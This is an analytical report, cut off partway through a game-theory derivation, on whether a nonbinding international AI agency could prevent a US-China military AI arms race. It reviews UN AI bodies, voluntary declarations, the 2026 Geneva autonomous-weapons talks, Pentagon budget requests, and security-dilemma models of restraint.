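# Whether a nonbinding international AI agency can prevent an AI arms race

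## The question and its terms

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which governments would jointly monitor, and perhaps limit, the development of artificial intelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested one in July 2023, and his suggestion drew comparisons with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. *We Need to Prevent a Global AI Arms Race Now* (2023), a commentary by Karryl Sagun-Trajano and Benjamin Ang published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reported that many people wanted AI to be governed like nuclear weapons, with a nonproliferation treaty and inspectors to look for violations. Governments have so far agreed on much less. Most of their AI commitments are nonbinding and exclude military uses, which raises the question of whether an agency based on such commitments could restrain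 a military race.

One reason to doubt that a nonbinding agency can prevent an arms race is that states accept weak bodies most readily where they have most reason to race, because such bodies barely restrict them. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Such a hotline is a confidence-building measure, a step to reduce misreading between rivals, and does not oblige either side to give up any programme. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted before the two leaders' November meeting in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks. If so, American willingness to talk depends on the state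 of the race and could shrink as China catches up.

The fact that rivals have agreed to a weak body is poor evidence that it restrains them. It might still do so, but anyone who claims it does has to show how.

### Legal force, verification and enforcement

People tend to call agreements "strong" or "toothless" as though a single scale ran between the two. At least three properties vary separately.

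A commitment is legally binding if it creates an obligation under international law, even if no one can enforce it. A nonbinding (or political) commitment is a promise between states that creates no legal obligation, though a government that breaks it can face political consequences. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps its commitment. Its value depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between a violation and its discovery by the other side. Enforcement means penalizing a state that breaks a commitment.

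Existing agreements combine these properties in different ways:

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Verified? | Who can impose costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes, by IAEA inspectors | Mainly the UN Security Council and individual states |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No | The Security Council, if a state complains to it |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | No, a political commitment | Yes, by IAEA inspectors | The other parties, by restoring sanctions |
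| Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles | No | No, states report their own launches and policies | No designated body |

(Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.)

The Biological Weapons Convention is legally binding but has no inspectors, while the Iran deal had inspectors but was not a treaty. The last column matters most for the AI debate because in every row, any serious penalty comes from states, acting alone or through the Security Council. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, contrasts military competition with financial markets, where a regulator can halt trading for everyone when automated traders send prices into a spiral. Rival militaries have no regulator above them, so the states themselves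 have to make any such halt.

An AI agency with no power to punish would be ordinary among international agencies. The IAEA differs from most proposed AI agencies because it can inspect for compliance with a legal obligation. A declaratory body can report, convene and recommend, but it cannot inspect by right, give orders or punish.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance is behaviour that matches a commitment, whatever caused it. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour that the agreement or body itself causes, so a state can comply fully with a commitment that has no effect on what it does.

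The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia comes close to this. In November 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over the following decade. The treaty, which he signed with Vladimir Putin six months later, set that range as the ceiling for the end of 2012. It may have made the cuts harder for later presidents to reverse. But American compliance is little evidence that the treaty produced the cuts, since Washington had chosen the number before there was a treaty. The treaty was legally binding, so even compliance with a binding agreement does not show that the agreement changed what a state did.

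A country can also break a promise that still changes its behaviour. During development of the V-22 Osprey, a US military aircraft with tilting rotors, managers under schedule pressure ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. The effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members, as Scharre recounts from a government investigation. Suppose the United States had promised other countries that it would complete every planned test, and the promise had led the programme to run 80. The United States would have broken the promise, but the promise would still have more than doubled the testing.

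Effectiveness is much harder to establish than compliance, because it requires estimating what a state would have done without the agreement. That estimate is especially hard to make for military AI, because the programmes are new and much of the baseline information is secret.

### What preventing a race would look like

In this report, an AI arms race is competition in which rival states speed up military or strategically decisive AI because each fears the other's progress. A military that buys AI tools to save on clerical staff is modernizing, but it is racing if it buys them sooner, or tests them less, because of what it thinks a rival is about to field.

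The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, raised the AI version in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if competitors let machines make decisions faster than humans could, even if the decisions were bad.

An agency might aim to prevent an AI arms race, slow it, or make it safer, and the evidence of success would differ for each aim. If it prevented a race, military AI budgets would grow at roughly the pace of other modernization, and governments would not start or speed up programmes in response to a rival's latest display. If it slowed the race, budgets would still climb, but less steeply each year, and the time from prototype to deployment would lengthen. Both sides would have to slow down, because otherwise one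 would fall behind. If it made the race safer, spending and deployment could keep rising, but militaries would finish their planned tests, grant fewer waivers, and tell one another enough about their procedures that none had to assume the worst.

Current readings on these measures are not encouraging, as far as outsiders can take them:

- **Fielding speed.** In September 2025 Chinese forces paraded drones that can fly autonomously beside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind and pressed companies to hurry, according to Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, in *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times report from 2026. The defence start-up Anduril then began making similar-looking drones in Ohio three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap with China, so the case fits both halves of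 the definition.
- **Testing.** Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 creates a Barrier Removal Board. It meets monthly and may waive any requirement that slows AI delivery, unless the requirement comes from statute, as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. Many of a military's testing rules are its own and not Congress's, so the power could presumably reach them. Whether the board has used it that way is a separate matter.
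- **Secrecy.** Frenkel and colleagues describe classified budgets, and operatives from China, the United States and Russia who watch one another's factory lines, parades and weapons deals to work out what the others have.

Secrecy is an awkward indicator, because a rise in it is a symptom of racing and also hides the other symptoms.

### Is "arms race" the right description?

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong phrase, and much of his objection still holds. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internal combustion engine, not a weapon, and that countries may gain more in the long run from its civilian uses than from its military ones. In his view, governments may well be in a technology race across whole economies, but that is different from an arms race.

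Scharre also applied a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by their rivalry and not by domestic causes. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year after inflation normal. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 to 25%. Scharre allowed that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but said they did not meet the spending condition. One estimate put US military research and development in AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he cited a figure of about 1% and remarked that this was "not even a priority",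 let alone a race.

The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, has since asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion of this, about 7%, under "next generation technology and autonomy". That sum consists of $53.6 billion for drones and related systems, $46 billion for AI infrastructure such as data centres, $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", the details of which are classified, and $500 million for projects meant to speed up AI adoption. A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The whole defence request rose by 44% in a year, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, far above Wallace's threshold.

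These figures are only requests, and the administration wanted Congress to pass the part of the budget containing the $102.5 billion separately, through the reconciliation procedure. The drone money is a multi-year investment, so comparing it with a single earlier year exaggerates the growth. It also includes $13.5 billion for logistics and $14.4 billion for defences against drones. The remaining $25.7 billion is still nearly twice the previous year's request for autonomous systems, though the categories may not match exactly.

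It is also unclear what to count as AI. The three budget lines with AI in their names total $48.9 billion, or 3.4% of the request. MeriTalk gives $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined. As a share of the request, either figure is several times Scharre's, although his covered only research and development, and most of the new money would buy compute (the processing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to train and run AI systems). The claim that military AI is a negligible part of the American budget no longer holds for the Pentagon's request.

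Wallace's test requires two states, however, and no public Chinese figure is comparable to the American one. The closest is a Washington consultancy's estimate, given to CBS News for *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, that China spent $158 billion on military equipment of all kinds in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. The estimate doesn't give a growth rate or separate AI from ships and artillery. By Wallace's definition, the American request looks like one side of an arms race, but the public record doesn't show whether China is the other side.

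Official talk of an AI arms race has grown faster than the evidence for one. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a US Under Secretary of Defense, said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In it Hegseth wrote that military AI is "going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and concluded that speed wins. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* describes the strategy as treating delay itself as a strategic risk. Scharre had advised against such talk in 2021, arguing that claims of an arms race encourage other states to take shortcuts.

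Beijing uses the phrase differently, as an accusation. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government blames an escalating arms race on "a certain country" that seeks "absolute strategic superiority". The passage concerns armaments in general. But Mokry (2025) notes in *The PRC’s Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that the paper also extends China's arms control agenda to AI, and she reads it as an attempt to shape the rules while contesting American behaviour. Chinese officials can thus call for restraint while Chinese forces parade autonomous drones. American officials could describe their own position in much the same way, since they agreed to talks in September.

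Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition". He told 80,000 Hours that a lead of some months in the best models matters little if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* agrees that armed forces need years to absorb the technology, but draws the more alarming conclusion that the side that deploys faster will win. Scharre's term is a weaker objection to "arms race" than it sounds, because states can race to adopt AI as well as to invent it, and shortcuts in testing happen during adoption.

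The general-purpose objection has held up best, and the events of 2026 have, if anything, strengthened it. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, can find weaknesses in computer software. The US National Security Agency has been testing it both to protect American military networks and to look for openings in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays New York Times reporting. A recently departed senior official likened giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". Nobody could have said that about a commercial product in Wallace's day. The definition above includes strategically decisive AI as well as weapons because a body that counted only drones would miss Mythos. Covering Mythos, however, would mean regulating the software industry.

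## The AI bodies that exist or are proposed, and what they may do about military AI

Governments deal with civilian and military AI in separate forums. They have created AI bodies at the UN whose mandates exclude military uses. They discuss military AI at a series of summits, in the General Assembly, and in Geneva, where talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. None of those discussions has yet produced a new legal obligation.

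| Body or text | Who belongs | What it may do | Military AI? | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Publish a yearly assessment | Excluded | Experts from both; Washington voted against the appointments |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Hold meetings | Excluded | Open to both |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries | Nothing; voluntary principles | Not addressed | Both signed |
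| World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed by China in 2025 | Coordinate rules and share technology, as proposed | Not part of the pitch | A Chinese initiative |
| Finnish-Norwegian call (2026) | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Proposes an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | Not mentioned | Neither signed at its launch |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | More than 50 states | Nothing; voluntary measures | Yes | Washington launched it; China stayed out |
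| REAIM declaration (2026) | 35 of the 85 countries attending | Nothing; voluntary principles | Yes | Neither signed |
| General Assembly resolutions | All UN members vote | Recommend | Yes | Washington now votes against |
| Autonomous-weapons talks in Geneva | 128 parties to a 1980 weapons convention | Draft rules, which could be binding, by consensus | Autonomous weapons only | Both take part |

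The clearest cases of both powers taking part are the New Delhi declaration and the Geneva talks. Taking part requires little of them, because the declaration is voluntary and covers civilian AI, and either power can veto any result of the Geneva talks.

### Proposals for an agency

Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, made one of the first detailed proposals in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They wanted an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would start as an informal forum and also draft standards, because states join loose organizations more readily than treaty bodies. They cited autonomous weapons as one reason to act quickly, and hoped that nonbinding rules would become binding over time.

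The 2023 proposals were much more ambitious. That May, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Above some threshold of capability or compute, their agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Guterres endorsed the comparison with the IAEA that summer, but said only member states could create such an agency.

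The advisory body that Guterres then appointed was more cautious. In its final report in 2024, it recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and said that an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce might be needed later if the risks grew more serious. Governments have since set up the panel and the dialogue at the UN, but not an agency.

The idea of an agency returned in September 2026, when Finland and Norway gathered signatures for *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability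 thresholds. The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but no leader of a nuclear-armed state.

These leaders did not mention military AI, beyond saying that AI must be used in line with international law. Their thresholds could still matter to militaries. A threshold defined by what a model can do would cover Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds software weaknesses, whether a bank or the National Security Agency was using it. But the institution would respond by convening governments, and the signatories did not say what those governments should do next or what the institution would verify. If it checked only what companies submitted, it would miss any model that a military trained in secret.

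Guterres asked for something looser two months later, when he opened an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown. In his speech on 23 November, he called for an international framework to manage AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. According to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, he said the summit could strengthen national approaches without assuming one model for every country. He listed practical steps, including comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from serious incidents and help for countries that want to test AI systems locally. He also warned against a race to the bottom on safety standards. Shared assessments might slow such a race among companies if customers or regulators acted on them, but they would do little about a race between armed forces, because armed forces do not submit their systems for comparison.

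### The civilian bodies

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 and confined both to the "non-military domain". The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Each year they write one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and present it to the dialogue for governments and others to discuss. Neither body can request information from a government or carry out inspections.

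The United States opposed even this panel, which its delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two Americans and two Chinese nevertheless sit on the panel.

The boundary of the non-military domain is unclear. The panel can presumably report that commercial models have become good at finding software vulnerabilities, since those models are civilian products. It is much less clear whether the panel could discuss what intelligence agencies do with them. Its most useful contribution to the military question may be a shared estimate of what AI systems can do, which rivals now have to piece together from parades and press releases. That would reduce some misjudgements, but governments tend to be most afraid of the capabilities their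 rivals keep secret.

The New Delhi declaration, issued at the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026, commits its signatories to voluntary cooperation on matters such as access to AI, economic growth and trustworthy systems. The United States and China both signed. At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told delegates that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. He had also objected to international bodies asserting centralized control when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2025. The administration evidently saw no contradiction between this position and signing the declaration, which suggests it thought the declaration required little.

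In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Li complained that AI governance was fragmented and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The proposal was aimed at developing countries that want access to AI. It did not include arms control, so China can promote the organization without offering to limit any of its own weapons.

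Making these arrangements binding would not by itself extend them to armed forces. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, legally binds the states that ratify it but does not cover matters of national defence.

### Voluntary texts on military AI

The main nonbinding text on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Bonnie Jenkins, then a US Under Secretary of State, presented it in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The February draft also included a promise of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it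 before publishing the final version in November 2023.

American officials presented such texts as an alternative to a treaty. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a trade publication that obtained a detailed statement from the State Department, they argued that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses of a technology that is still changing quickly, but only in the countries that complied. Voluntary measures, they said, could be specific from the start and leave each military free to adapt them. Their point about compliance is the stronger one. If compliance cannot be checked, a ban restricts honest states more than dishonest ones, and an honest state that expects this has good reason to stay out. Opponents of a new treaty also argue that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. They think militaries need good practice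 instead, which a voluntary text can supply.

That case assumed that the major military powers would at least accept voluntary measures, but they have become less willing to. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. China declined to endorse the more detailed text of the 2024 summit in Seoul. According to the trade site BTW Media, only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a nonbinding statement about human control, clear lines of command and risk assessment. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Canada and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not, although the statement was close to what the United States had been promoting three years before. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said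 that governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries went ahead.

US votes at the UN have moved in the same direction. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passes nonbinding recommendations. In 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In 2025 the vote was 156 to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025), and the committee named "the risk of an emerging arms race" among its concerns. The full General Assembly then adopted the text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6.

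In October 2026 the committee went further and called for negotiations without losing support, as 163 states voted in favour. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. A few weeks later North Korea boasted of a new torpedo system that uses AI.

Support for resolutions on military AI shrinks when they concern weapons that the major powers already hold. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in November 2025 the First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, while a second resolution, on the risks of putting AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons, got 115 votes, with 8 against and 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, France, Russia,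 Israel and North Korea were among the nine states that opposed the nuclear resolution in the full Assembly. France still signed the REAIM text two months later, which suggests that a state can favour norms for military AI in general and resist them for the systems its own security depends on.

### How the Geneva talks reached a mandate to "elaborate"

The autonomous-weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons whose effects are indiscriminate or excessively cruel. Its parties have adopted separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers. A protocol on autonomous weapons would legally bind the states that ratified it. The convention is the only forum in the table that has been working towards a binding rule on military AI.

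Its parties decide by consensus, so in practice each of the 128 has a veto. States have long used that power on procedure as well as substance. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, reported that some had prevented debate at earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It thought this was why the convention had trouble finding a chair for its five-yearly review conference in 2026.

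The conference started from a text that a group of government experts had been drafting. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March 2026 the draft included "context appropriate human judgment and control" as a way to make weapons that select and attack targets comply with the law. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was already saying that Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument would realistically pass without one, and that even nonbinding elements were hard to agree on. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Belgium warned the other delegations against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs.

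In early September the group agreed on a text. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the AFP news agency, described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Three weeks later, it became public that the text had been weakened. 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Xinhua report, relayed a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. On the last day, behind closed doors, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review targets identified by AI before a strike. They also removed a reference to ethical considerations. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, a team nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Xinhua is a Chinese state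 agency with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but it was relaying an American newspaper's reporting.

The review conference met from 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it open negotiations on a treaty. The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account rests on what delegates told him in the corridors. By his account the mandate shrank as follows:

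1. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted it within a year.
2. By Thursday evening the operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone knew what a framework protocol was.
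4. During Friday night the majority tried "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and nonbinding elements.
5. At about two in the morning the text proposed to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
6. By half past three both were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

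Julien Thoni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, confirmed part of this. He told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The consensus rule let Russia weaken the text as well as block it. The experts' old mandate ended with the conference, so if the parties failed to agree, the talks would have had no mandate for 2027. That would have hurt the states that wanted a treaty and done little harm to the others. So each time Russia held out, the majority accepted a weaker text rather than end up with none. A state that is content with no agreement can keep holding out until the draft imposes no obligations on it.

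Diplomats fought hardest over the verb "elaborate" in the Geneva experts' mandate, but the loss of a noun that meant a binding agreement was probably more serious. The experts are to elaborate an "instrument", which could be anything from a protocol to a list of good practices. The 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up the committee to draft the UN's cybercrime treaty, sponsored by Russia, also used "elaborate", but it called for a convention, which is binding. In 2027 and 2028 the Geneva experts will work on how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and on other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend what legal form the result should take, according to the Turkish broadcaster A News. Any recommendation to make it binding will need consensus again.

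### Who resists binding rules

Counts of the majority vary because they measure different things. The 163 states in the First Committee voted for negotiating an instrument, which is not quite the same as a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports a Stop Killer Robots tally of some 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that around 100 countries at the conference backed binding rules on a fairly short timetable. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, counted only about a dozen opponents, but they include the United States, Russia and Israel and so hold a large share of the world's military AI.

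China is harder to place. It was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution, but in the expert group it has sided with the United States, Russia and Israel on one point, insisting that the rules cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted. Most states wanted to drop the word. In a 2022 working paper, China also defined unacceptable autonomous weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. A weapon would have to be lethal, free of human control throughout its operation, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what its designers expected. A drone with an off switch would not qualify. China could probably accept a ban in those terms without cancelling any weapon it is known to have.

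In 2023 the United States objected to binding rules and argued that voluntary measures were better. Since 2025 it has also voted against recommendations, declined to sign voluntary principles and helped to remove safety language from a text with no legal force. An agency could therefore not expect American support merely because it was nonbinding. The United States has, however, accepted government-to-government contact that it can control, such as the incident channel with China.

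### What supporters and critics make of the 2026 mandate

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. She told reporters that a legally binding instrument was still possible, A News reported, and urged states to start immediately on the strongest text they could get. The new mandate is a little better than the one it replaces. Since 2023 the experts' task had been to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they must produce the instrument itself within two years.

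Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down and said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons on battlefields. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition, had called for a treaty to be negotiated within a year, before armed forces came to depend on such weapons. The concern about delay is a good one if dependence makes weapons harder to give up, because a government that has built its air defence around autonomous interceptors would then reject a treaty in 2030 that it might have accepted in 2020.

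The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which oversees the laws of war, is more concerned with what the rules contain. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. It argues that a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. In September, American and Russian diplomats removed the predictability requirement, among others. If it is not restored, even a binding protocol will lack the ICRC's central demand.

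Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, was the harshest critic. He told reporters that states had again decided it was enough to talk while the weapons "enable atrocities", according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). His description of the record is fair, but it leaves open what the alternative would achieve. Løvold and Stop Killer Robots both point to routes outside the convention, and the General Assembly is the obvious one because it decides by vote. A majority there could open treaty negotiations without Russian or American consent, but it could not make either country join. The resulting treaty would mostly bind states that are not in the arms race, at least at first, and its effect on the others would depend on stigma and pressure from allies.

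### Have any of these texts changed a weapon or a doctrine?

There is no well-documented case of a government cancelling, delaying or redesigning a weapon because of a declaration, resolution or draft described above. This is weak evidence that the texts have failed, since militaries seldom explain such decisions and many of the texts are recent. Legal advisers may also have used them in undisclosed internal arguments. The effect would be easiest to find in countries that had no policy on military AI until they endorsed the Political Declaration, but those countries' programmes rarely drive an arms race.

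In the American case, which is the best documented, national doctrine has mostly shaped international texts rather than the other way around. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, two years before the Geneva talks began. The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American diplomats then spent years promoting the word "judgment" in Geneva, where many other delegations preferred "control", and the March 2026 draft contained both words. The Political Declaration came a few weeks after a revision of the directive and closely resembles it. As with the Moscow Treaty, the United States decided its own policy before making an international commitment to it.

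The declaration has not clearly held the United States to its own policy either. Endorsing states promise rigorous testing, but Hegseth gave his Barrier Removal Board the power to waive the department's testing rules. Nobody has shown that the board has waived a test the declaration would require.

In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and by late September the administration had not published a new version, according to 谭's account of the Washington Post's reporting. Several provisions of the 2023 version, including the reliance on human judgment to check what autonomous systems do, resemble those that American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. The delegation may have been clearing the way for a looser directive, or the United States may intend to keep the rules for itself but not want them in an international text. The new directive should help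 show which explanation is right.

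## Why states race, and when a declaration can stop them

In A Coruña, Ruben Brekelmans described a reluctance to accept limits while adversaries went ahead. This reluctance is an example of the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives a classic account of how a state can threaten others without meaning them harm. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. No higher authority could protect either country from the other.

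Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the Persian-Afghan border. If Britain alone built a line to the Seistan region, it would gain a defensive advantage; if Russia alone built one, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but it would still be much better off than if only Russia had built. The memorandum's author therefore favoured building and, as Jervis points out, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

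An international body can at least put that possibility on the agenda. Whether this changes what anyone builds depends on how each side ranks the four possible outcomes.

### Two games

Game theorists use four letters to label a state's possible payoffs. T is its payoff from racing while the other state holds back, R from mutual restraint, P from mutual racing, and S from holding back while the other races. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate two common ways of ranking the outcomes.

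| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival holds back | 3 | 5 |
| R: both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| P: both race | 1 | 1 |
| S: it holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but each may chase a rabbit if he doubts the others will stay. States in this position race only because they fear their rival will.

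Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. If the state holds back too, it gets 4 if the rival holds back and 0 if the rival races, or 4p on average. If it races, it gets 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if the rival races, or 1 + 2p on average. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 1 + 2p, which means p is at least 0.5.

At p = 0.4, holding back is worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so the state races. If a credible declaration of restraint from the rival raises p to 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so the state holds back. The declaration changes the state's choice without inspections, threats or any change in the payoffs.

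This is the best case for a declaratory body, but it depends heavily on the promises being credible. A state that intends to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races too, so it also wants its rival to believe its promise of restraint. Since sincere and insincere states both have reason to sign, a signature alone reveals little. A rival learns more from steps that would set back a state that intends to race, such as cancelling a visible programme. It may also learn from steps that contradict a promise. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, for example, gives a Chinese analyst little reason to raise p in response to American promises about testing.

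The effect of a declaration or a public failure also depends on where p starts. A declaration that raises p from 0.2 to 0.4 changes nothing, but a public failure that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 can start a race. An agency that holds high-profile negotiations risks such a failure.

Jervis thought the fear of getting S, the payoff for being exploited, drove the security dilemma most strongly. If S were 0.5 instead of 0, a state would hold back once p reached one third. States that can survive being cheated need less trust to hold back, which is a reason to combine promises of restraint with defences that don't threaten anyone.

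In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever it expects its rival to do. Racing gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. In a single round, even a sincere declaration therefore changes nothing by itself. Both states race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint.

### Repeated play and the detection lag

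Arms competitions usually last for years, and repetition can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state holds back until it discovers that the other is racing, then races permanently, and that cheating stays hidden for k rounds. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. δ is low if the government is impatient or expects the contest to end soon.

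A state that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T for k rounds and P from then on:

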